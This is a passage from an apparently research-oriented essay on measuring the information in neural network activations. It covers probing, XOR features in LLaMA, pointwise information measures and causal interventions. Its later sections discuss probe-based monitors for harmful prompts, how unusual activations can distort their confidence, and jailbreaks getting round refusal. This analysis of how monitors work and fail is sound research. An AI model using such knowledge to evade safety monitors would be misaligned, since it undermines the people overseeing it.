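| R_min | no | yes | no | yes |
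| I_ccs | no | no | yes | yes |
| I_∪ | two sources only | no | yes | yes |

Defenders of negative parts interpret them as misinformation. Scarantino's measure is similarly negative when a signal makes a fact less probable. The amount of redundancy depends on which measure is used. For the activation with a tense unit and a number unit, I_sx gives 0.415 bits, I_min gives 1 bit, and BROJA gives 0 bits.

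One can avoid choosing a measure of redundancy by computing a single average instead of a full decomposition. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, add up the information that each source supplies alone and divide by the information that all the sources supply together. The result is the average number of individual sources that supply a given piece of the information. It is 2 for the unit in the news-and-captions dataset, 0 for the agreement unit, and 1 for the disputed case. It also stays practical for many sources, whereas a full decomposition has 18 parts for three sources and 7,579 for five.

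Researchers have nonetheless applied the full decomposition to pairs of components in language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It records the length of each head's output vector at every token and estimates how much synergy and redundancy between heads persists over time. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), disabling the synergistic heads disproportionately damaged performance on complex tasks. But a vector's length leaves out most of what the vector contains. The study's redundancy measure also takes the smaller of two mutual informations, which in the disputed case would give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Some of the measured synergy between heads may therefore be two independent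 contributions.

### Exclusive-or in a language model

The exclusive-or of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes that a linear boundary can compute all 16 yes-or-no functions of two features except exclusive-or and its opposite. If a model stores two features along two directions, a linear probe can find their exclusive-or only if the activation also varies along a third direction.

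Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in an online discussion that language models often contain that direction, even when it has no obvious use. Sam Marks thought this absurd and ran an experiment to refute it, which he reported in a January 2024 Alignment Forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. He took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and 1,500 negated ones such as "The city of Turin is not in Italy", and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He trained linear probes on 80% of the activations at the last token of layer 14 in LLaMA-2-13B and tested them on the other 20%.

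The probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the exclusive-or of every pair he tried, including "begins with Alice" and "contains not", whose exclusive-or has no natural meaning. This held when he moved the names to the end, and also for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

The baseline is 75%, not 50%, because a linear probe can get three of the four cases right, as it can with agreement errors. The activations have 5,120 entries and there were only about 2,400 training sentences, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the training data, but that wouldn't help it on the test sentences. Marks also shuffled the model's weights, which kept the number of dimensions the same, and the probe for "Alice" and "not" no longer beat 75%.

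Attempts to reproduce the result, reported in the comments, gave less clear results. One reader used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, each prefixed with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes exceeded 90% accuracy on the name and on the review's sentiment, but reached at most 75% on their exclusive-or, no better than the baseline. The reader had low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. The evidence is therefore strong for one model on short, formulaic inputs, but limited for other models and inputs.

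### Where the extra direction comes from

Shah's explanation is that the extra direction is useful. If a and b are 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, and x is their exclusive-or, then later layers can compute any function of the two features as a weighted sum of a, b, x and a constant. For instance, "a and b" is (a + b − x)/2. A model might compute many combinations before it has determined which ones it will need. But it is unlikely to compute all of them, because even ten features have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

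In other explanations, the direction is a by-product. Marks gave the most weight to the idea that a probe adds up weak clues from many features that the model computes for other purposes. A commenter suggested interference instead. If the same attention heads help record both features, they may record one slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, shows in a toy network how by-products of this sort can arise. He trained one layer of units to compute "both present" for every pair of 100 inputs, only three of which were on at a time. Each unit gave every input a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, and output zero if its total was negative. For any two inputs, three of the resulting types of unit are enough to compute exclusive-or, although nobody trained the network to do so:

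| Inputs present | Type 1 (0.1, −0.25) | Type 2 (−0.25, 0.1) | Type 3 (−0.25, −0.25) | Type 1 + Type 2 − 2 × Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Each unit also adds a constant of 0.05. The table ignores noise from the other 98 inputs, which the network reduces by averaging over many units.)

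This can't fully explain the LLaMA results, because shuffling LLaMA's weights removed the exclusive-or that Marks had tested. Newgas, by contrast, found a similar pattern when he froze the first layer at random weights. In another commenter's experiment, linear probes could recover exclusive-or from random networks only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Shuffling may have destroyed whatever redundancy the trained model had, which would help reconcile the two results.

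### What a probe for a combination establishes

A linear probe for "past and plural" will usually succeed if the activation stores tense and number along separate directions, even if nothing in the model has combined them. Its success therefore adds little to the two separate results. (It isn't guaranteed, because a flat boundary may fail if the activations are spread out instead of falling into four tight groups.)

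If a model makes arbitrary exclusive-ors available, a linear probe is likely to detect agreement errors whether or not the model checks agreement. Success would then be less informative than it used to look. A linear probe can't compute these errors from the two features alone, so on the view of Hewitt and colleagues, success seemed to confirm a hypothesis that could easily have been false. A sensible control is to probe the same layer for the exclusive-or of two unrelated features, such as "plural subject" and "begins with Alice". If that probe does just as well, the result for agreement is no evidence of a special mechanism.

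Marks suspects that this has already misled people who probe for truth. Suppose each input is a film review followed by "The sentiment of this review is positive" or "The sentiment of this review is negative". A probe could do well at telling correct statements from incorrect ones without detecting truth, by checking whether "great" in the review and "positive" in the statement are both present or both absent. This check is the negation of an exclusive-or of the two words' presence.

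### When a second feature shifts

Exclusive-or directions also give probes a new way to fail. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature *a* on inputs that all lack feature *b*. On those inputs, *a* and the exclusive-or of *a* and *b* are the same, so the probe learns a mixture of their directions. On inputs that have *b*, the exclusive-or is the opposite of *a*, and the two parts of the mixture pull against each other. If the directions are at right angles and the activation varies by s_a along one and s_x along the other, the separation between inputs with and without *a* is proportional to

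s_a² − s_x².

If the exclusive-or direction is the weaker of the two, the probe still works, but with less margin for noise. If the two are equally strong, its accuracy falls to chance, and if the exclusive-or direction is stronger, it gives the wrong answer nearly every time. Keeping *b* constant in the training data is enough to cause this failure, whereas an ordinary spurious correlation requires *b* to vary with *a*.

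In Marks's experiment, a truth probe trained on sentences with "Alice" worked well on sentences with "Bob", but one trained on plain statements did less well on negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined this problem with negation across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the probes ranked the negated statements correctly.

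Poulis and colleagues also measured one direction that separates true statements from false ones regardless of negation, and another that reverses for negated statements. The reversing direction corresponds to the exclusive-or of "true" and "contains not". At layer 7 it explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for the general direction. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. This is roughly what the formula predicts, though the two directions needn't be at right angles.

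The reversing direction, however, presumably tracks whether the city and the country belong together, so it isn't an arbitrary combination. A model can work out that match before it takes "not" into account. On this view, the match is the basic feature, and the truth of the whole sentence is the exclusive-or of the match and the presence of "not". Mutual information can't show which feature is basic, since any two of the three facts determine the third.

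A probe might classify every plain statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, half of each true, the probe's output alone carries 0 bits about truth. It carries 1 bit for someone who also knows which statements are negated. This information is synergistic with negation, meaning that it is available only by combining the probe's output with knowledge of whether the statement is negated.

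Training on both kinds of statement removes the ambiguity, because only truth then matches all the labels. For features that nobody has thought to vary, a researcher has to hope that the exclusive-or direction is weak. Marks's visualisations give this some support: "contains not" and "begins with Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth direction. Newgas suggests why probes might favour the simple feature anyway. In his toy network, the absolute values of the weights that read an exclusive-or add up to twice those of the weights that read a single input, and the usual training methods for probes penalise large weights.

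## How much information does a single activation carry?

All the amounts measured so far are averages over many inputs. But someone who wants to explain one mistake, or decide whether one prompt is dangerous, has only one activation, and a fixed activation has zero mutual information with anything. The counterfactual theory applies to single events, but it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of an amount.

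Another approach is to divide the average into the contributions of individual inputs. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, say this is perfectly valid but point out that the probabilities must still describe the whole population. So even a figure for one activation depends on the reference distribution.

### Certainty relative to a probe

Harding starts from the principle that a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. A value of 0.7 in some unit means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the unit behaves on other inputs. A successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on test inputs is below some threshold, is a way of decoding activations. If the probe g turns the activation h(s) into probabilities for the labels, the information that h(s) carries about the concept relative to g is

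−H(g(h(s))),

the negative entropy of the probe's prediction. The more certain the prediction, the higher the figure. For a yes-or-no concept it is −1 bit when the probe gives each answer 50%, −0.47 when it gives one of them 90%, and 0 when it is certain.

The true label doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a probe, given BERT's activation for "John danced waltzes across the room", assigns "waltzes" a 99% probability of being a verb and a 1% probability of being a noun. The measure is −0.08 bits, close to its maximum, even though "waltzes" is a noun. Harding intends this because she wants to distinguish an activation that misrepresents a property from one that carries nothing about it.

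Harding's definition is the same in the first version of the paper, from June 2023, and in the version revised after peer review. The revision adds a comparison with Shea's requirements that a correlation hold across some region and for a common reason. Harding argues that a successful probe demonstrates both, since it generalises to inputs it hasn't seen. This seems too generous, because a probe that relies on the length of reviews will also generalise to unseen reviews from the same collection, where hostile ones happen to be long. But the comparison does clarify what the measure means for one input. The probe's prediction estimates how probable each label is given this activation, and its certainty reflects how far one could exploit the correlation on this input with this probe.

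A more practical problem is that the measure doesn't account for how uncertain the label was beforehand. If 99% of inputs have a concept, a probe that ignores the activation and always answers "99%" scores −0.08 bits on every input, as high as the probe for "waltzes". A score of −1 bit means that the probe has learned nothing from the activation if the concept is a balanced yes-or-no one, but with 16 equally common part-of-speech tags, it could mean that the probe has narrowed them down to two.

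Subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the initial uncertainty, H(Z) − H(g(h(s))), fixes both problems. The probe that ignores the activation then gets 0 bits, and the one that narrows 16 tags to two gets 3 bits. Since H(Z) is the same for every input, this change doesn't affect how activations rank on a single concept.

### Less uncertain, or further from the old prediction?

Neuroscientists had already met this problem when they asked how much a single response of a neuron conveys about what an animal sees. Deweese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, showed that the usual answer has a flaw, because the amounts from successive observations don't add up. They proposed another and proved that it is the only one whose amounts do. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, sets out the formulas. Applied to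 one activation *a*, they are

drop in entropy = H(Z) − H(Z | h = a),

divergence = Σ p(z | a) log₂ [p(z | a) / p(z)].

Deweese and Meister proposed the drop in entropy, which measures how much less uncertain the label has become. The older measure, which Bezzi traces to the information theorist Robert Fano, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. It measures how far the prediction has moved. With the true probabilities, both measures average to the mutual information, as do the infinitely many weighted averages of the two. Bezzi reports that the divergence is the only one that is never negative.

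The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose that 99% of the prompts a company receives are harmless, and that an activation moves the prediction for one prompt from 99% harmless to 50%. The entropy was about 0.08 bits and is now 1 bit, so the drop is about −0.92 bits. The divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) ≈ 2.33 bits.

The company has gained information here, since the probability of harm has gone up from 1% to 50%. But the company is less certain than before, and the drop in entropy measures only the gain in certainty. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of how neurons encode stimuli, describes the same effect. When most stimuli are of a few common kinds, weak evidence of an unusual one at first raises the entropy, even as it makes the true stimulus more probable.

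The two measures can have the same average and still disagree completely about which activations are informative. Take 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and suppose that a probe gives 50% to all the harmful ones and to 100 harmless ones, and is rightly certain that the rest are harmless:

| Prediction | Prompts | Drop in entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% harmless | 200 | −0.919 bits | 2.329 bits |
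| 100% harmless | 9,800 | 0.081 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Average over all prompts | | 0.061 bits | 0.061 bits |

The informative activations are the 9,800 routine ones if we measure information by the drop in entropy, but mainly the 200 that someone should look at if we measure it by the divergence.

Bezzi gives a similar example with a rat on a track. A neuron fires at a variable rate when the rat is at one location and is silent everywhere else. That location is the most informative about the neuron's response when measured by the divergence, as one would expect, but it can be the least informative when measured by the drop in entropy, because silence is easier to predict than a variable rate.

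The divergence has its own defect, which appears when there is a second reading. Suppose that the activation at a later token moves the prediction for the same prompt from 50% harmless to 1%:

| Change in the prediction | Drop in entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 99% to 50% | −0.92 bits | 2.33 bits |
| From 50% to 1% | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Sum of the two steps | 0 bits | 3.25 bits |
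| From 99% to 1% in one step | 0 bits | 6.50 bits |

The drops in uncertainty add up correctly, but the divergences total 3.25 bits when the two readings are taken separately and 6.50 bits when they are taken together. However, the drop for the whole change is zero, because a prediction of 1% is exactly as certain as a prediction of 99%. By this measure, a company that goes from near certainty that a prompt is harmless to near certainty that it is harmful has gained no information.

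The divergence adds up over *concepts*. Its value for tense and number together is its value for tense plus the expected further divergence for number once the tense is known. (Bezzi notes the counterpart in neuroscience, with the roles of stimulus and response exchanged.) Additivity fails only for successive readings, so someone who looks at one activation per input may never notice.

If all the labels are equally likely beforehand, the drop in entropy and the divergence are equal, and neither can be negative. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* uses the drop in entropy to study cells in the eye that respond to moving bars of light. The study treats all directions of motion as equally likely, so the divergence would have given the same results. The two measures also agree in probing experiments with balanced datasets, but they can differ when monitoring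 for rare events, because the labels aren't equally likely.

### Scoring the true label

None of these measures shows whether the prediction was right. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define one that does, *pointwise* usable information. Harding remarks that usable information applies only to whole sets of activations. That is true of the original definition, but Ethayarajh and colleagues had already extended it to single inputs. If z is the true label, the pointwise usable information is

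log₂ [q(z | h) / q(z)],

where q(z | h) is the probability that the best predictor in the family gives to z after reading the activation, and q(z) is the probability that the best predictor gives to z without it. The average over the reference distribution is the usable information. This is Scarantino's graded measure, with a predictor's probabilities in place of the true ones and the true label in place of an arbitrary fact.

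The figure is negative if the activation makes the true label less probable, and Wibral and colleagues call such an observation "misinformative". Here are all four measures for a balanced concept and for the company's prompts:

| Prediction and truth | Negative entropy | Drop in entropy | Divergence | Pointwise usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% past tense, and it is past | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
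| 99% past tense, but it isn't past | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −5.64 |
| 50% harmless (99% before), and it is harmless | −1 | −0.92 | 2.33 | −0.99 |
| 50% harmless (99% before), but it is harmful | −1 | −0.92 | 2.33 | 5.64 |

Only pointwise usable information reflects the confident error in the second row. The last two rows show how it relates to the divergence. If the 50% prediction is accurate, the two cases are equally common, and their values of −0.99 and 5.64 average to 2.33, which is the divergence. The divergence is therefore the pointwise usable information we should expect, given the activation, before learning the true label.

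A probe can classify a prompt correctly and still get a negative score. If its prediction for a harmless prompt falls from 99% harmless to 80%, the classification is still correct, but the score is −0.31 bits. If its prediction for a harmful prompt falls from 99% harmless to 60%, the classification is still wrong, but the score is 5.32 bits because the probability of harm has risen from 1% to 40%.

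Ethayarajh and colleagues applied their measure to texts, not activations. They fine-tuned BERT twice for each dataset, once with the texts and once with empty strings in their place, and compared the probabilities the two versions gave to the correct label. In the SNLI dataset, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The texts BERT classified correctly scored 3.03 bits higher on average than those it got wrong. On CoLA, a set of sentences linguists have judged grammatical or ungrammatical, the difference was 2.45 bits.

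The lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA included "Wash you!", at −4.6 bits, and "Cynthia chewed", at −3.5 bits, both officially labelled ungrammatical. For "Wash you!", BERT gave that label about a twenty-fifth as much probability with the sentence as without it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences had the wrong label. A very low score can therefore come from the input, the predictor or a labelling error, and someone has to examine the case to find out which.

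*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023), which builds on this work, interprets a low score as a sign that the input contains little information. That fits a score near zero, where reading the input hardly changes the probability of the true label, but not a score of −5.64 bits, where reading the input makes the true label much less probable.

Scores for single inputs also depend on the predictor and the population. Different models' scores for the same inputs had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect "That was great!" to score differently as a restaurant review and as a film review, even with the same family of predictors. A researcher who uses one probe's score to explain a mistake should therefore check whether other probes that do equally well on the test set give a similar score.

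### Monitoring one input, averaging over many

A monitor that judges prompts as they arrive can't use pointwise usable information, because the true label isn't known yet. Of the other three measures, the divergence suits it best. Negative entropy and the drop in entropy are both lowest when the predicted probability reaches 50%, so a monitor that treated low values as a lack of information would ignore the prompts it is meant to catch.

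The divergence doesn't indicate direction. If 99% of prompts were harmful, an activation that moved the prediction to 50% would also score 2.33 bits, even though it lowered the probability of harm. A monitor should therefore decide whether to raise an alarm based on the predicted probability and how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful prompt is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise the alarm whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Scarantino's measure for the label "harmful" can also show how much the activation contributed and in which direction. When the prediction rises from 1% to 50%, it gives log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.64 bits. This measure doesn't require the true label, because the label of interest is fixed in advance, and the amounts from successive readings add up.

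These measures rely on the probe's probabilities being roughly right for the prompt. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so an unusual prompt that produces very large activations can push the probability of one answer close to 1 for no good reason. Negative entropy, the drop and the divergence would then all be high.

For an average over a labelled dataset, pointwise usable information is the better choice. The choice matters because researchers have only a probe's probabilities. With the true probabilities, the drop, the divergence and the pointwise measure would all average to the mutual information. The earlier probe for a balanced concept is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99.9% probability to its answer. Its drop in entropy and its divergence both average 0.99 bits, which suggests that the activations reveal almost everything about the concept. Its pointwise scores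 average about 0.002 bits, which is the weak but valid lower bound that the probe's loss establishes. The 0.99 figure isn't a bound, because a probe can raise it by assigning more extreme probabilities without becoming more accurate.

A researcher can also average the pointwise scores over part of a dataset, for instance to compare long sentences with short ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend this for finding which inputs are harder for a given predictor. They add that the average over the long sentences isn't the usable information for long sentences alone, because the best predictor for the whole dataset may not be the best one for long sentences.

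## Does the model use the information its activations carry?

A probe can perfectly read information from a model's activations even when the model's output doesn't depend on that information at all. Suppose one unit at layer 10 is on for past-tense sentences, but every later weight on that unit is zero. The unit carries 1 bit about tense, and a linear probe can extract all of it, but switching the unit off would change nothing downstream. Training adjusts the weights only according to the output, so it does little to remove such unused information. A language model that gives every prompt its own activation also retains facts it is unlikely to need, such as whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime.

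### Removing the units that probes like best

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared the information that probes can decode from four image classifiers with the information the classifiers rely on. For a class such as "bookcase", they measured each unit's selectivity (how much more it responded to bookcases than to other images) and its average activity. They used both measures to sort each layer's units into 16 groups of equal size, then trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they ablated each group by setting its outputs to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

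Probes did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. In AlexNet, however, ablating the group that was both the most selective and the most active usually did far more damage than ablating its neighbours. Removing that group from the third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while removing any group from any layer lowered "junco", a kind of bird, by no more than 60. Hayne and colleagues write that deleting the groups with high probe scores had no effect. That can't be true of all of them, since the most damaging group was also among the most selective, but most of the selective groups seemed dispensable.

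For some of these groups, the test was almost certain to find no effect. A unit that responds much less to bookcases than to other images already has a fairly low activation when the input is a bookcase, and Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on images of the class. Setting such a unit to zero changes little, even if the network relies on that low activation. Testing for this reliance would require raising the unit's activation.

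### Harding's test for use

By Harding's definition, a model uses the information an activation carries about a concept if reducing that information, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, would make the model do its task worse. The alteration *a*, which changes the activation h(s) to a(h(s)), must meet two conditions.

- *Ablate*: H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))) for every successful probe *g* for the concept that is a plausible stand-in for the way later layers read it. In other words, all of these probes become less certain.
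- *Control*: for every other concept, the predictions of all such probes stay approximately the same, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The control condition guards against wrongly concluding that a model uses a piece of information. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ... at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher then removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT gives the two verbs about equal probability. This would suggest that BERT was using grammatical number, unless the alteration also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, which alone could explain the result.

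A small change to the activation may be enough to meet the ablate condition, since any loss of certainty counts. It is hard to check that every plausible probe has become less certain, because nobody knows how later layers read the information. Probes can only stand in for those layers, and Harding considers it an open problem which probes are plausible stand-ins. If a researcher removes only what one probe reads, later layers may get the same information another way, and she will wrongly conclude that they don't use it. Harding suggests training several different probes and treating them as a sample.

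A popular method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), partly achieves this. It trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe on what is left until linear probes fail. A nonlinear probe can still succeed afterwards. INLP also leaves linear probes completely uncertain, when the ablate condition only requires them to be a little less certain. Probes for other concepts may partly rely on the deleted directions, and such overlap is unavoidable once there are more concepts than dimensions.

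The control condition covers every other concept, and no one can train probes for all of them. Taken literally, it is probably impossible to meet. "Past and plural" is a different concept from "past", so the probability its probes give has to stay at, say, 99%. But a sentence is at least as likely to be past as to be past and plural, so if the probes are consistent, the probability of "past" can't fall below 99%. Harding accepts that experiments will only approximate the condition. She suggests controlling for the concepts that appear in some plausible explanation of the behaviour, making the smallest alteration that works, and comparing its side effects with those of random alterations of the same size.

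She tests explanations for BERT's mistakes in a similar way. To test whether BERT labelled "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it treated "waltzes" as a verb, one would move the probes' predictions towards "noun", leave the rest unchanged, and see whether BERT became more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

### Counterfactual mutual information

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* puts use into numbers without training a probe to measure it. The concept here is a property of the word the model produces *next*, such as whether a verb is singular ("walks") or plural ("walk"). The method splits the activation from which the model computes that word into two parts at right angles:

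h = h∥ + h⊥,

where h∥ lies in the concept subspace (a single direction, for a concept with two values) and h⊥ is everything else. If the split is right, h⊥ should carry no information about number.

Ordinary mutual information is a bad test of whether a deletion removed the right part of an activation. Suppose a model produces only two words, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. One direction in the activation encodes grammatical number and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the number direction is the right thing to do, but the verb still reveals the number, because "go" is always singular here and "walk" is always plural. What remains of the activation has 0.88 bits of mutual information with number, which is all of number's entropy. Reducing this to zero would require deleting the verb direction too.

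The remedy is to break the correlation before measuring. Take the concept part from one context and the rest from another, chosen independently, so that

q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) p(h⊥).

Then add the two parts together, let the model compute its next word from the sum, and record whether that word is singular or plural. In the example, this gives:

| The rest comes from a context for | Concept part from a "goes" context (70%) | Concept part from a "walk" context (30%) |
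|---|---|---|
| "go" | goes | go |
| "walk" | walks | walk |

The next word is singular 70% of the time, whichever verb the rest of the activation, h⊥, encodes. The counterfactual mutual information between number and h⊥ is therefore zero, as it should be, and the concept part carries the full 0.88 bits about number.

The paper used an existing method, LEACE, to find the concept direction in real models, because searching for the best direction by the paper's own measure would take too much computation. It reports four ratios, each ideally 1. Erasure is the share of the information about the concept that is absent from the rest of the activation, and encapsulation is the share that the concept part supplies. Containment is high if the concept part carries no information about the next word beyond the concept, and stability is high if the rest keeps all of that other information.

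| | Number, GPT-2 Large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 | Mean, including restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

(A ratio can exceed 1 because its numerator and denominator come from different distributions.) So a single direction supplies about half of the information about number, and over a fifth remains elsewhere. The paper's results don't show whether this is because correlations caused LEACE to err or because the models don't encode number linearly. For the restaurant reviews, where the concepts were opinions on things like food and noise, erasure usually looked much worse when measured by ordinary mutual information. Much of the remaining information was probably correlated with the concept without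 affecting the word the model chose.

An experiment in controlling the models' output supports the result for number. The researchers replaced the concept part with one from contexts that call for either a singular or a plural verb, then checked which form the model preferred. Both English models chose the form that matched the replacement almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct form. The replacement failed for French gender.

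As in the probabilistic theory, this measure is an average over a population, comes in degrees, and depends on which contexts one samples. Like the counterfactual theory, it uses cases that never occur, such as "walks" in the example, to separate the concept from whatever happens to accompany it. But it measures how the output changes when the activation is changed, whereas Cohen and Meskin's conditional is about how the activation would differ if the fact were different. It also doesn't require deciding which alternative is closest, since replacements are drawn from the whole population. A drawback is that some of the combined activations may be unlike any that the model ever produces.

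### How well do the interventions work?

Harding's conditions are pass or fail, but Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned similar requirements into scores in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ... the door", where it should prefer "locks" to "lock". Each intervention was meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") in the activation at the gap without affecting the number of the other noun ("keys"). They checked the result with separate validation probes, trained on different sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were independent.

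*Completeness* is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's prediction and the intended one. If the aim is to turn singular into plural, the intended prediction is 100% plural. If the aim is to remove the information, it is 50% each, and the distance is doubled so that scores still run from 0 to 1. For example, if the probe still says 90% singular after a removal, the distance is 0.4 and the completeness is 0.2. *Selectivity* measures how little the prediction for the other noun moves. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.) *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, so that doing nothing doesn't earn a good score. These are the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

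| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | reverses the number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | reverses the number, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | reverses the number, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | reverses the number, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes the number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
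| RLACE | removes the number, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods, which adjust the activation until a small neural network changes its prediction, did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods did worst at almost every layer.

AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP, but it moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting the directions they use. Canby and colleagues suggest that AlterRep does so much better because changing a subject's number to plural gives an activation that corresponds to a possible input, such as a sentence with "boys", while removing the number doesn't, since every subject has one. The validation probes were trained only on activations from real sentences, so they may also have been a poor guide to how much INLP had removed. Counterfactual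 mutual information partly avoids this problem because it always fills the concept part of the activation with a value from a real context.

BERT's accuracy started at 98.6%, and more reliable interventions generally reduced it more. So if a removal method barely affects a model's accuracy, that is weak evidence that the model wasn't using the information, because much of it may still be there. The selectivity scores can also overstate how well an intervention meets Harding's control condition, because they cover only one other concept. An intervention could preserve the information about whether "keys" is singular or plural and still damage the information about which noun is the subject.

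### When either of two components would be enough

Even an intervention that works as intended can miss a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same time. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time implies that neither rock broke it.

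The same can happen in a network. Suppose a unit adds up the outputs of two earlier units, each of which is 1 for plural subjects, but its own output is capped at 1. For a plural subject, switching off one of the earlier units leaves the output at 1, while switching off both lowers it to 0. In Cohen and Meskin's thermometer example, the angel standing by to set the reading is a similar backup, but one step earlier, between the world and the signal. Redundancy may also explain Hayne and colleagues' results. The network may have used a group of units and still been able to do without it because other groups did the same job.

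In a related case, researchers have found "backup heads" in language models, which are attention heads that take over only when another head fails. Ablating the main head shows that it matters, but researchers can discover the backup only after ablating the main head.

One remedy is to ablate components together, but a thousand components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to switch components on as well as off. With a singular subject, both of the earlier units are at 0, and setting either one to 1 changes the later unit to 1 as well. This shows that each is sufficient, although neither is necessary. More varied inputs also help, because two components that do the same thing on one kind of text may differ on another.

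Missing a few causes may matter even if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would consistently miss those kinds. Effects in a network come in degrees, so removing one of two overlapping causes often still makes a small difference, but researchers usually discard effects below some threshold. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model. Causes there usually add up, which makes each of them detectable. Mueller's objection is therefore well supported for backups, and more speculative for simultaneous causes like the two rocks.

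His other objection is that counterfactual dependence doesn't reliably pass along chains, which is also a problem for the counterfactual theory of information. A component may affect a later one that affects the output, yet have little effect on the output itself. Researchers had found a feature in Pythia-70m that helps to continue numbered lists. Their method kept only components that affect the output, so it didn't show where the feature came from. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead, and found earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. A test that measures only effects on the final output could have counted the information in these earlier features as unused.

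### Which causal claims do interventions support?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about models by the kind of evidence they need, following Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention has that effect under the conditions tested. It doesn't by itself show that the layer contains *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). A claim about one prompt, such as that a certain change would have made the model refuse it, needs counterfactual evidence.

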